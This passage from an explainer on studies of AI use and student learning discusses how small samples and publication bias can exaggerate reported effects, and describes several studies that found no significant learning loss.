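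Small studies are the most vulnerable. With two groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the smallest difference that reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance is about

$$d_{\min}\approx 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

The smallest difference that would be statistically significant is 0.51 standard deviations for the 61 students in the ChatGPT study and about 0.17 for the 585 people in the second fractions experiment. If AI use lowered an unaided score by 0.2 standard deviations and many teams ran studies with 61 people, only about one in nine would get a significant result. If journals accepted only those studies, every published estimate would be at least two and a half times the true size.

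The bias could exaggerate harm or benefit. A journalist may prefer a study in which ChatGPT damages creativity, while a company that sells AI tutors may prefer one in which students learn twice as much. Three teams (Kumar and colleagues; Liu, Zhou and colleagues; Maier and colleagues) registered their experiments in advance, which helps but doesn't force anyone to publish a dull result.

Some studies have not detected a loss of learning. Maier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of coding studies in which AI raised productivity while people had it but had no significant effect on learning. Kewenig and colleagues describe a study by Dumlao and co-authors, who used records from a large US university to compare courses that were more and less exposed to AI. The arrival of ChatGPT had no significant effect on grades, and students reported understanding their courses equally well. This is mildly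 reassuring, but grades can include homework done with AI, and students who have learned less may not realize it.
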